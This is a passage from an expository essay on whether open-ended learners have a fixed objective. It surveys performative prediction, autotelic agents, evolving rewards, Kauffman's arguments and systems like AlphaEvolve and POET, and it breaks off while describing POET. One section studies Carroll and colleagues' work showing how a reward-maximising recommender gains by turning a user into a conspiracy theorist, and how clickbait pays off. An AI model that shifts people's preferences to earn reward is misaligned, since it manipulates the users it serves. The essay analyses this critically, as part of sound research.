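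Nobody can compute K in general, so the experiments compared the agent with a copy that stops learning. In the main test, the agent observed only its own actions. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a changing wave that a fixed linear predictor could follow only briefly. The nonlinear network produced no predictable pattern. Adding layers to the linear network helped much more than widening them.

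We can test whether a learner still benefits from learning by comparing it with a frozen copy of itself. But this test has the same weakness as the flux if we use it to rank learners. Suppose we freeze a copy of each moving-target learner. Over the next 100 rounds, the faster learner's loss averages about 0.39 less per round than its frozen copy's. The slower learner's loss averages about 0.84 less, because its frozen copy starts further behind. The slower learner therefore gets the higher score, even though its own loss is 100 times the faster learner's.

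Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that maximises reward. They don't claim that interactivity measures success at a particular task. The main test can't test the speculation, because its agents have no outside world to learn about. A better test would check whether agents with higher interactivity also have lower dynamic regret when somebody else moves the target.

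## What if the learner changes its own objective?

A program that forecasts electricity demand may change that demand through its forecasts. If it predicts a shortage, factories may shut down for the day and prevent the shortage. In such cases, the learner helps determine what it will have to learn next.

### Predictions that change the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that customers may also rearrange their finances to get a better score, until the bank's model no longer works. The bank can retrain the model on the new data, but customers will then respond to the new model.

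Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model again.

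In an example from one of Perdomo and colleagues' proofs, the model is a single number θ, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome. The constant ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Retraining sets θ to the latest outcome. If θ starts at 0, retraining gives the following results for three values of ε.

| ε | Successive values of θ | Loss once each is in use |
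|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.063, 0.016 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7 | 1, 4, 16, 64 |

When ε is 0.5, θ approaches 2, which is both stable and optimal because a prediction of 2 produces an outcome of 2. When ε is 1, the outcome always exceeds the prediction by 1. Retraining removes all the error on the old data, but deploying the new prediction brings it back. No θ is stable, and every θ has the same performative risk, so the run as a whole improves nothing even though each step is optimisation.

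When ε is 2, retraining makes the predictions steadily worse, even though a prediction of −1 would be exactly right.

The run with ε = 1 has a direction, since θ rises by 1 in every round and would do so again if someone reset it. "The prediction keeps growing" therefore passes the working test for an informative description, but "the predictions keep getting better" fails. Dynamic regret is misleading here too. A comparator that matched every outcome would have zero loss, but if anyone had deployed its predictions, the outcomes would have moved away from them too.

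Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ ÷ β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ ÷ γ, which is below 1, so this distance is a Lyapunov function. For the squared loss in the example, the condition is ε < 1.

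But a stable model need not be optimal. Suppose there are two kinds of coin, and we predict that the first kind will land heads with probability ½ + θ. The true probability is ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a more confident prediction makes heads more likely. (The second kind works the same way, but with tails.) This is one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Average squared error |
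|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, which makes its predictions less accurate as probabilities. But they also make the coin more predictable, which lowers the performative risk by more than the exaggeration raises it. If we start with the optimal model and retrain, θ moves back towards 0.25 and the performative risk rises, so retraining doesn't minimise it.

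Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that minimise the performative risk directly. They also identify conditions under which this risk is convex and therefore easier to minimise. Their approach can turn the problem back into ordinary optimisation because Perdomo and colleagues assume that D never changes, so deploying the same model at different times always produces the same distribution of data. The performative risk is then a fixed outer objective, although the designer usually doesn't know D in advance. But minimising the performative risk rewards a learner for making people more predictable, which those people may not want.

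### Whose preferences count?

This problem is more serious if the learner's objective is to satisfy people whose preferences it can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. They add the person's cognitive state, c, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can affect both the outside state s and the person, according to the probabilities

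P(s′, c′ | s, c, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_c(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. By his original preferences, the first one is worth −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, showing him a conspiracy theory at each of ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Showing them every time beats leaving him alone whenever the run is longer than two steps.

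We could judge the system by a different standard. Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

| Standard | How it judges what the system does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each moment | Encourages changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | By their preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial | By their preferences at the start | Can stop people changing their minds, or make them miserable |
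| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on those preferences, and can still encourage unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but without altering how they develop | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and some influence pays off at once |
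| Privileged | By one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible set of preferences must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The initial standard seems safest because later preferences don't count, so a system gains nothing directly by changing them. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind.

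A system that follows a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is.

Looking only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either. Clickbait gets more attention now but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a short-sighted system will choose it and a far-sighted one may not. Influencing Bob raises reward only later, so there it is the far-sighted system that may do it. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who can change once and can't change back. A system that adds up real-time rewards will always bring about the change if it looks far enough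 ahead and the change leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that avoids it.

One reward function covers both jobs for the robot that sweeps when a light is red and carries boxes when it is green. We could treat Bob's cognitive state like the light and include it in the state of the world, but the comparison is limited because the robot can't operate the light. If it could, and sweeping earned more, it would turn the light red. As Carroll and colleagues point out, including Bob's cognitive state also doesn't settle which of his reward functions should count. If we use whichever one he has at the time, we have chosen the real-time standard.

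Once we choose an outer objective that gives each possible history a number, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, although its state may have to include the history. So we can model the system as an optimiser even if preferences change. But the mathematics doesn't determine which outer objective we should choose. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with difficult music that Bob would come to love, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would approve of the influence.

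Carroll and colleagues use very simple examples and assume that we know every reward function a person might have. These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

### Agents that set their own goals

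Other agents change their objectives by choosing their own goals. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others call agents "autotelic" if they generate goals for themselves and learn to achieve them. A robot arm might first try to touch a block and later to stack one block on another. Each goal has its own reward function, so the current objective changes whenever the agent picks a new goal.

The agent still needs a rule for picking goals. A common one favours goals with the most learning progress, meaning those where the agent's success rate is rising fastest. Suppose the arm's success rate at stacking blocks has recently risen from 20% to 50%, while its rate has stayed at 100% for touching a nearby block and at 0% for touching one beyond its reach. The rule selects stacking. Once the arm has mastered stacking, its success rate stops rising and the rule favours another goal. Some versions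 also count falling success rates, so that the agent returns to skills it is losing.

We can state this rule before the run and use it to predict how the learner will respond to disturbances. If someone damages the arm so that it starts dropping blocks, a version of the rule that counts falling success rates should send the learner back to practise stacking.

Whether learning progress amounts to an outer objective depends on how we add it up. If a fall in success rate counts as negative progress, an agent's total progress on each goal is its final success rate minus its initial one. With ten goals, the total can't exceed 10, which the agent reaches by going from never achieving any of them to always achieving all of them. If a fall counts as positive progress, the total can grow for ever. An agent that can remember only one skill at a time could alternate between two skills, adding to its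 total whenever it learned one and forgot the other, without becoming more capable. For learning to continue without such repetition, the agent needs new goals, and a rule for choosing among existing goals doesn't provide them.

### Rewards that parents pass on

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) objects to rewarding exploration or novelty for its own sake. A designer who does this has already decided that the agent should explore above all else, and the agent may abandon useful behaviour because it is no longer new. Bailey wants to avoid giving agents any permanent definition of success, and uses survival to define success implicitly.

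Bailey's agents are simulated creatures that live on a small patch of ground, eat plants, reproduce and die. They share one neural network, which keeps learning from their combined experience. A creature's reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including the food it eats, its offspring, the coins it collects and the pain it feels. Pain includes a penalty for dying early. The weight on pain never changes, but mothers can pass on altered versions of the other six weights.

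Each creature inherits these weights from its mother, along with the amount of each kind of reward it is expected to have earned by a given age. When it becomes a mother, the algorithm, called RULE, compares its actual rewards with the expected amounts. If it has earned more from food than expected, for example, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight and expectation for food. If it has earned less, both go down. Creatures that die without becoming mothers pass on nothing, so the weights tend to shift towards rewarding the behaviour of those that reproduce.

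To test this, Bailey started the creatures with a reward for collecting useless coins. Each coin initially earned 0.3, the same as eating one unit of food. This did little harm when coins were scarce, but with 50 or more every ten seconds, creatures whose behaviour was fixed spent so much time collecting them that the population always died out. Bailey then increased the supply gradually, from 10 every ten seconds to 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds of simulated time, and kept increasing it after that.

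| What could change | Populations that survived the slower increase | Populations that survived the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, reward weights and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the populations that survived, the weight on coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. The creatures still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer neglected food and reproduction to look for more.

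In another experiment, the coins acted as vitamins that gave creatures energy and made them more likely to reproduce. The weight on the coins rose to its maximum of 1, and all 12 populations survived. When the coins were mildly poisonous, the weight fell almost to zero and 9 of 12 populations survived a slow increase. All 12 populations given a stronger poison at the faster rate died out. Creatures that had never seen coins, and started with almost no reward for them, learned to collect vitamin coins but continued to ignore useless ones.

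These results are good evidence that changing the reward weights helped, but they don't show that a fixed reward function was bound to fail. A weight of 0.03 on coins from the start might have saved the populations whose rewards couldn't change, though the designer would have had to know that coins would become a danger. Bailey also accepts that a learner with the original rewards might have discovered how to survive after many attempts. Early death carried a penalty, so ignoring most of the coins could have earned more reward overall. The populations died out before they found such a policy, and the experiment didn't let them start again.

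If we treat survival as the fixed outer objective, we can define it as a function that equals 1 while a population exists and 0 afterwards. This function sets a condition that populations must meet, but it doesn't rank the ways of meeting it. The algorithm doesn't calculate it either. RULE strengthens whatever mothers did more of than expected, whether or not that helps the population. If a habit let some mothers have more offspring by taking food from others, RULE would probably strengthen it even if the population shrank, as with the sharers and thieves.

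It is still useful to describe the reward weights as changing in ways that help the population survive. This description correctly predicts opposite responses to vitamins and poisons. But it fails when the disturbance is too fast, and it didn't predict that allowing genes to change as well would reduce survivals from 10 out of 12 to none. It also doesn't specify which way of life will emerge. Under the slower increase, creatures whose genes could change became smaller and shorter-lived, and large populations of them eventually collected almost all the coins.

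Bailey describes the aim as maximising an "unobservable success metric", but doesn't expect anyone to find a unique metric in a realistic open-ended environment. Even the final weights might not reveal it. For example, the reward for eating might rise to its maximum because eating starves a rival species that competes for space, but an observer could take this as evidence that food itself is what matters. Bailey concludes that such goals will probably remain hidden. If so, they fail the working test, because nobody can state them in advance.

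However, the designer fixed the seven kinds of reward, the weight on pain and the rule for updating the other weights. The penalty for dying early also gives each creature a direct reason to survive, so survival isn't purely implicit. The creatures can change how much they value coins, but they can't change how RULE works in the way that a program might rewrite its own code.

The learner could also exploit the arrangement by behaving in ways that raise the weights, which would make its later rewards larger. Bailey looked for this in populations with a constant supply of coins and found no systematic rise in the weights. This is reassuring for a simple environment, but Bailey leaves open whether agents in a more complicated one would find ways to raise them.

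### Learning in response to stress

In *Learning Beyond Optimization*, Ran (2026) tries to remove the objective altogether. Ran argues that most alternatives to an external goal, such as rewarding accurate prediction, just replace it with another number to optimise. Even learning rules without a written objective often reduce a hidden Lyapunov function. Ran proposes that a system should instead monitor the health of its own activity and change its structure only when a problem persists.

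Ran's model is a network whose activity changes quickly while its connections usually stay fixed. At each step, a formula gives the recent activity a "badness" score between 0 and 1. The score is high if the activity has slowed down compared with its earlier speed and also lacks a stable average pattern. The system then updates its stress level, Z:

new Z = (1 − λ) × old Z + λ × badness

The constant λ is small, so stress builds up slowly. If λ were 0.01, for example, a single bad step could raise stress by at most 0.01. If badness stayed at 0.8, stress would take 98 steps to rise from zero to 0.5.

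When stress passes a threshold, the system can change the connections for a limited period. It moves them a little towards a pattern calculated from which parts of the network have recently varied together. The badness score includes a penalty for these periods. If stress doesn't fall enough, the system ends the period early and later tries a shorter one.

In the simulations, stress repeatedly built up, triggered a period of change in the network's connections and then declined over hundreds of steps. The connections stayed the same between these periods. When Ran let them change all the time, the network remained stable, but its connections drifted continuously and it had no distinct periods of learning.

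Ran's criticism of other methods partly applies to this one, because low stress is a fixed standard of success. Badness is a single number, and the designer chose its formula and the stress thresholds before the run. The system also checks whether stress is falling and stops a change that isn't reducing it.

But stress determines only when the connections change, and recent activity determines how, so the system doesn't follow the gradient of stress downhill. Stress also rises again between periods of change, so it isn't a Lyapunov function. The system is more like a thermostat than a program that searches for a minimum. We could treat the low-stress states, or the whole cycle of rising and falling stress, as a target configuration set in Flint's sense. Under either description, we would expect stress to come back down if someone scrambled the connections, but Ran doesn't report testing this.

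Low stress is also a questionable sign of healthy activity. In the general theory, getting stuck in a small region counts as a failure. But in the simulated version, badness is the product of a score for slowness and a score for lacking a stable pattern. A network stuck in one strong pattern should therefore have a low badness score and nothing to make it change.

The simulations give the network no task, so they can't show whether it learns anything useful. Ran calls this approach "viability-driven" learning and leaves open whether it could support open-ended intelligence. It is also unclear how much of the fall in stress comes from the changes in the connections. High stress triggers each period of change, so stress is always high at the start, and the added costs disappear when the period ends. A better comparison would keep the same triggers and costs but change the connections at random.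 If stress fell just as reliably, the particular changes Ran chose would not explain the recovery.

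## Can there be an objective if the set of possibilities itself grows?

Bailey's creatures were limited to the seven kinds of reward they started with. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several colleagues argue that life has no such fixed list, because evolution keeps creating functions that nobody could have named beforehand. If nobody can say what the possibilities are, an objective function may have nothing to score.

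### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, ask how many uses a screwdriver has. People can use it to drive screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut, or spear a fish by tying it to a stick. Nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection in 1265, and nobody knows which uses will appear over the next thousand years. Kauffman and Roli call a possible use an affordance, a term from psychology for what an object lets an animal do.

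Their main biological example is the swim bladder, which probably evolved from the lungs of lungfish. According to *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"*, water got into the lungs of some fish, and the ratio of air to water could indicate neutral buoyancy, at which a fish neither sinks nor rises. Natural selection had not previously acted on the features of the lung that made this possible.

We can set out the argument as follows:

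1. The number of uses of an object is indefinite. It isn't any particular number, and we can't establish that it is infinite either.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. We can't deduce one use from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't infer from this that its corners will crack coconuts.
4. Therefore no algorithm can list all the uses of an object or, in general, find new ones.
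5. Organisms evolve partly by exploiting new uses of what they already have, and the resulting functions affect which organisms survive.
6. Therefore a model of evolution would need variables that nobody can list in advance.
7. Therefore nobody can write down, in advance, a law or an objective function that covers the whole process.

Kauffman and his colleagues state the last step for laws of motion, but it applies equally to objective functions. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) derives the fourth step from the first two alone. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) calls the uses infinite, but *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) explains that "indefinite" means only that nobody can know them all in advance. This correction matters because an infinite set can be easy to list, as the whole numbers are.

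The fourth step is the weakest. A computer can list every finite string of letters, starting with the shortest, and any use that someone could describe in writing appears somewhere in this list. Kauffman and Roli object that we don't yet have the symbols to name future uses. But people in 1265 had the letters to spell "short circuit", even though the phrase would have meant nothing to them. The list doesn't indicate which strings describe uses that work. So the argument gives good reason to doubt that we can pick out the useful possibilities beforehand, but it doesn't show that no list contains them.

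Kauffman and Roli go further and conclude that set theory, and with it numbers and equations, can't apply to how new uses emerge. One of their reasons is that we can't prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But two sets are identical if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can prove it. Mathematicians also reason about sets that no algorithm can list, such as the set of all computer programs that never stop.

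The third premise depends on how we describe the object. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could discover that the block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together only in predefined ways. If we add sticky tape and a cutter, the old list of pieces and connections no longer covers everything we can build. However, a simulation that represented the shape and strength of the plastic could include the cut pieces.

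### Three levels of novelty

In a talk at the York workshop, reported by Taylor and colleagues, Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that something is novel only relative to a model. He called novelty within a model "variation" and novelty that changes the model "innovation". He used "emergence" for novelty that changes the meta-model, which describes the kinds of things a model might contain.

Suppose a biologist's model describes each fish by its speed and lung volume, and the meta-model allows only individual animals with measurable organs.

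| Level | What appears | What an objective function would need |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | A fish with larger lungs | Nothing new |
| Innovation | A fish with a swim bladder | A way to score the new organ |
| Emergence | A colony of fish that reproduces as a single unit | A way to score a new kind of candidate |

New variables don't always require a new objective. Alastair Channon, another speaker at York, mentioned evolving strings of ones and zeros, where longer strings do better. The strings keep gaining new positions, but we can always score them by length. The insatiable bandit likewise has a rule that covers every switch the agent has yet to try. The difficulty comes when the old rule doesn't determine how much a new feature is worth. For example, a score based on speed and lung volume doesn't tell us how to value a swim bladder. Counting surviving offspring would let us value it,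 but only after we had seen its effects.

The level of novelty also depends partly on the modeller's choices. If the biologist had included swim-bladder volume from the start and set it to zero, the same fish would be an example of variation rather than innovation.

Banzhaf also argued that novelty can be practically unlimited without unlimited complexity. The number of combinations at any one level is finite, but each new level greatly increases it. For example, suppose the same rule produces the objects at every level, by joining three things from the level below in order. Ten kinds of part then make 1,000 objects at the first level, a billion at the second and 10²⁷ at the third.

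### Does one fixed space contain everything?

The main reply to Kauffman is that the set of possibilities never grows. Every organism is an arrangement of matter, and every digital organism is part of a program's state. The space of all possible arrangements or programs included swim bladders before any existed. Only the part of that space within reach grows. Kauffman calls this part the adjacent possible.

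*Towards a physics of evolution* describes a model of this kind. It starts with a fixed list of possible elements and tracks how many of each exist as elements combine to make new ones. Under some conditions growth soon stops, and under others the system eventually produces all or almost all of the elements. The adjacent possible can therefore expand within a fixed list. But the modeller has to provide that list, and new elements eventually run out.

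Kauffman and Roli consider a version of this reply and give two answers. One is that biology explains an organism's parts in terms of the whole. Hearts exist, for example, because they pump blood and so keep animals alive. This doesn't refute the reply, because an animal with a heart is an arrangement of matter however we explain it. Their other answer, that we can't choose a suitable space unless we already know the relevant variables and laws, is much stronger. A list of particle positions may describe a swim bladder completely, but we couldn't use it to recognise a swim bladder or judge its value without further knowledge.

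The space is also too large for us to assume that evolution will eventually reach every possibility. Kauffman and Roli calculate that there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins made of 200 amino acids. Suppose that for 10¹⁷ seconds, about the age of the universe, each of its roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made a new protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, about the smallest unit of time. They would have made only 10¹⁴⁰. On these figures, making all 10²⁶⁰ would take 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe, although Kauffman and Roli write 10³⁷.

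But size alone doesn't make an objective useless. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 ones and zeros, more than there are proteins in this example. If the objective is to have as many ones as possible, a program can flip each position in turn and keep the changes that help. It reaches the best string after at most 1,000 trials.

We could also define an objective on the space of physical states. If physical laws are deterministic, we could assign 1 to every state of the Earth that leads to living organisms a million years later, and 0 to every other state. This function is fixed and has a short definition, but to evaluate it we would have to simulate the next million years or wait for them to pass. Like Conley's function, it would describe where the system goes without helping us predict it, so it would fail the working test for an informative description.

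*A third transition in science?* adds that if we don't know the space of outcomes, we can't assign probabilities or have well-founded expectations. That claim is too strong for outcomes we can describe with finite strings. We could give shorter descriptions more weight, as Orseau and colleagues did for goals, and so assign some probability to things nobody has thought of. However, the most complete versions of this approach require probabilities that generally can't be computed.

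In *Are Minds Computable?*, Gershenson (2011) replies to Kauffman's related argument that Turing machines (idealised computers) can't compute minds. Gershenson accepts that one Turing machine can model several interacting machines if their interactions are deterministic and precisely defined. The limit comes from inputs that arrive during the run and aren't known in advance. If this also holds for evolution, we may lack information about the environment rather than a space in which to represent it.

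### What the undecidability theorem proves

Even when the rules and the space of states are fixed, there may be no general method for answering some questions about a process. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) prove a result of this kind in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*. They assume that the system is deterministic and has infinitely many possible states, and that a program can compute its state at any time. The environment may change, but a program must be able to compute it too.

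A state counts as adapted if a program below a certain length can compute the environment from it. For example, an organism's genome might be adapted if a short set of rules could turn it into the coordinates of food on a grid. The theorem concerns systems that reach adapted states infinitely often, even if they lose their adaptation in between.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also need a measure of complexity that ignores randomness. One of their measures is sophistication. A nearly shortest description of an object is split into a program, which captures the object's structure, and data, which supply the rest. The object's sophistication is the length of the program. A million random digits score low because the program need only copy the data, and a million zeros score low because a very short program can produce them.

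Strong open-ended evolution requires complexity to keep reaching new highs without ever falling back too far. A program that prints every string in order doesn't qualify, because it keeps producing simple strings among the complex ones. The theorem is that if a series of adapted states shows strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute the times at which those states occur. Any program that lists only correct times can list only finitely many of them.

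To see why, suppose a program could calculate the time of adapted state number i. We could combine it with the system's rules to produce that state from i alone. The combined program has a fixed length, and i is only data. For infinitely many values of i, the state's sophistication would then be at most a fixed amount plus about log log i. In base 2, log log i is only about 10 even when i is 1 followed by 300 zeros. Sophistication would keep returning to this very low level, so the series couldn't show strong open-ended evolution.

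Despite this result, we can still find adapted states by running every sufficiently short program on every state, a few steps at a time, and recording each success. If there are infinitely many adapted states, this search will find infinitely many of them. But no program can select an infinite series of them whose complexity keeps rising in the required way. The theorem can therefore apply only to a selection of adapted states, not to the complete list.

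The proof covers sophistication and two related measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for every adequate measure of complexity, but they acknowledge that an algorithm by Charles Bennett challenges this conjecture. They don't prove that living things show strong open-ended evolution. Kauffman can't use the theorem directly either, because it assumes the kind of fixed, computable system that he denies can represent the biosphere.

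Their example of strong open-ended evolution comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The organisms are programs, and the fittest is the one that runs longest among those that eventually stop. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will stop, so the system's rule for choosing the next organism isn't computable. The example therefore falls outside the theorem's assumptions, and they don't give a computable example.

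Chaitin's model is nevertheless a good test of whether an objective can exist when nobody can predict the discoveries. The objective, "run as long as possible but eventually stop", is short and fixed, and it applies to every program. It has no endpoint because a longer program can always run for longer. If someone replaced the current organism with one that stopped sooner, we could predict that running times would start rising again. But we would have no general way to calculate which program would come next, or even to score every candidate.

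### Rebuilding possibilities and recombining parts

The growth of possibilities is central to López-Díaz and Gershenson's account of living systems in *A Matter of Time* (2026). They distinguish agency, in which a system anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, from open-endedness. To be open-ended, a system must be able to rebuild the variables, measurements, means of action and standards that define what it will take to survive, not just move within a fixed set of possibilities.

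By this definition, Bailey's creatures aren't open-ended, because they can't add new senses or kinds of reward. The lineage of fish that evolved a swim bladder is a better candidate, since it gained a new quantity to respond to and a new condition to maintain.

López-Díaz and Gershenson represent such systems with a network of probabilities that depends on context, physical make-up and earlier interactions. Kauffman and Roli think the emergence of new functions can't be described mathematically even to this extent. If a fixed rule determines how the network changes, the apparent growth takes place within a larger fixed model. Without such a rule, we may be able to describe each change only after it happens. "Remain viable" could still be a constant instruction, but it wouldn't be a usable outer objective, because the system keeps changing what viability requires.

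*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) starts from a finite set of reusable parts, called primitives. These include simple operations like comparing two things or measuring a distance. Rules of composition join the parts, and the "closure" is everything the rules can produce from them. For instance, if we start with 0 and may add 1 as often as we like, the closure is all the whole numbers.

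One proposal is to measure progress by whether a system learns a smaller, more reusable set of parts while widening the range of things it can make from them. One example is the immune system, which combines a finite set of gene segments into an essentially unlimited variety of antibodies, including some that work against germs the body has never encountered. This shows that recombination can solve problems nobody specified in advance, but not that it can produce every kind of new function.

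The size of the closure can't be the outer objective, because it may be infinite from the start. If we add ½ as a second starting number, we can also make 1½, 2½ and so on, but the closure was already infinite. We could instead check whether each new closure contains the previous one, but that would show growth without showing whether the additions were useful.

Momennejad and Raileanu propose training a model to predict the next primitive, p, and composition rule, c, in a solution:

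loss = −log P(next p and c | earlier steps, world)

A model that gives the correct next step a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that step (using natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Minimising this loss is an explicit objective, but on its own it rewards predicting the solutions in the training data rather than finding new ones.

They therefore add pressure to describe successful solutions with as few parts as possible. Suppose 12 navigation tasks all use the same three steps: calculate a distance, compare it with a threshold, and choose a branch. Writing out every step takes 36 symbols. Defining a name for the sequence takes four symbols, and using the name 12 times takes 12 more, for a total of 16. For a fixed collection of solutions, total length is a fixed outer objective, and a shortest description exists. But no algorithm can find the shortest program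 in every case, so a system would have to approximate it.

Momennejad and Raileanu suggest that an agent could keep learning by inventing variations on worlds it has mastered and practising in them. As its collection of solutions grew, the agent would need to decide when a wider range of abilities justified a larger set of parts. They value both a wide range of abilities and a small set of parts, but don't give a formula that balances the two as the worlds change. Their framework supplies an outer objective for compressing a given collection of solutions, but not yet for the whole open-ended process. They also don't report training a system with it.

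Naming a useful sequence doesn't enlarge the closure either, because the original parts could already produce it. But it can help an agent reach more of the closure. If an agent can plan only six steps ahead, and each step can be a named sequence of three basic steps, it can plan up to 18 basic steps ahead. This kind of progress fits within a fixed space. To escape Roli and colleagues' objection, the agent would also have to discover parts that it couldn't make from those it already had.

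### Facts about evolution and choices of model

Some of this disagreement is factual. Roli and colleagues claim that only living organisms can produce truly open-ended evolution, so attempts to create it with algorithms must fail. Nathaniel Virgo suggested at York that open-endedness is a property of the fitness landscape rather than of evolution itself. He tentatively proposed that computer systems might need only larger search spaces, richer fitness functions, larger populations, weaker selection and more time. Experiments could help decide between these views if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as a new function.

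Without such an agreement, Roli and colleagues' claim is hard to test. They say an algorithm can't generate properties that were not "at least implicitly" part of its original description of the world. If that description implicitly includes everything that follows from the program's rules and inputs, no output could count against the claim. If it includes only what the designers expected, an unexpected function would be evidence against the claim.

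Roli and colleagues also hold that an algorithm can't want anything, because it doesn't have to maintain itself as an organism does. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger discusses a related difference between organisms and algorithms, the ability to judge which problems are relevant. Whether a machine could acquire this ability depends partly on the facts and partly on whether we require the machine to have needs of its own.

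The disagreement about the space of all physical states is mostly about what counts as a model. Someone who only wants a fixed space that could contain the whole history of life can accept the space of particle positions. Kauffman wants the model's variables to include the functions that matter to organisms, so he needs more than particle positions. Both sides could agree about every fact in the history of the swim bladder and still disagree about whether the model included the possibility of a swim bladder from the start.

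## What do working open-ended AI systems keep fixed, and what do they change?

Some of this disagreement is easier to judge by looking at particular programs, because we can list which parts of each program stay fixed during a run. Since 2019, researchers have built several systems that they describe as open-ended. Each changes something that ordinary optimisation usually keeps fixed, such as the tasks, the opponents or the learner's own code. But each also keeps some parts fixed, and from those we can learn a good deal about whether the system has an outer objective and where its progress is likely to stop.

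### A fixed evaluator

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind (2025), is a useful baseline because it uses many of the same techniques but keeps a fixed objective. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system whose candidates are programs. A large language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results.

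Suppose a user wants to use AlphaEvolve to place 11 points in a square so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. The evaluator runs each program and returns the smallest distance between any two points the program produces. This score can't keep improving forever, because some arrangement is best, even if AlphaEvolve never finds it.

A fixed evaluator also makes it easy to compare systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Systems that invent their own tasks are harder to compare because they have no common scale.

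However, the evaluator stays fixed only during a run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. In the example, if the user forgot to check that the points lie inside the square, they would get points far outside it, and would have to correct the evaluator and start again. If we count the user as part of the process, the objective changes from one run to the next, and the user selects it using their own judgement.

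### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) changes the tasks during a run. The learners are simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network. The tasks are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

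POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

1. It makes altered copies of terrains whose walkers score at least 200. It keeps a copy only if the walker that starts there scores between 50 and 300, so that the terrain is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel copies.
2. It trains each walker on its own terrain, using a method that tries random changes to the network and moves towards those that score well.
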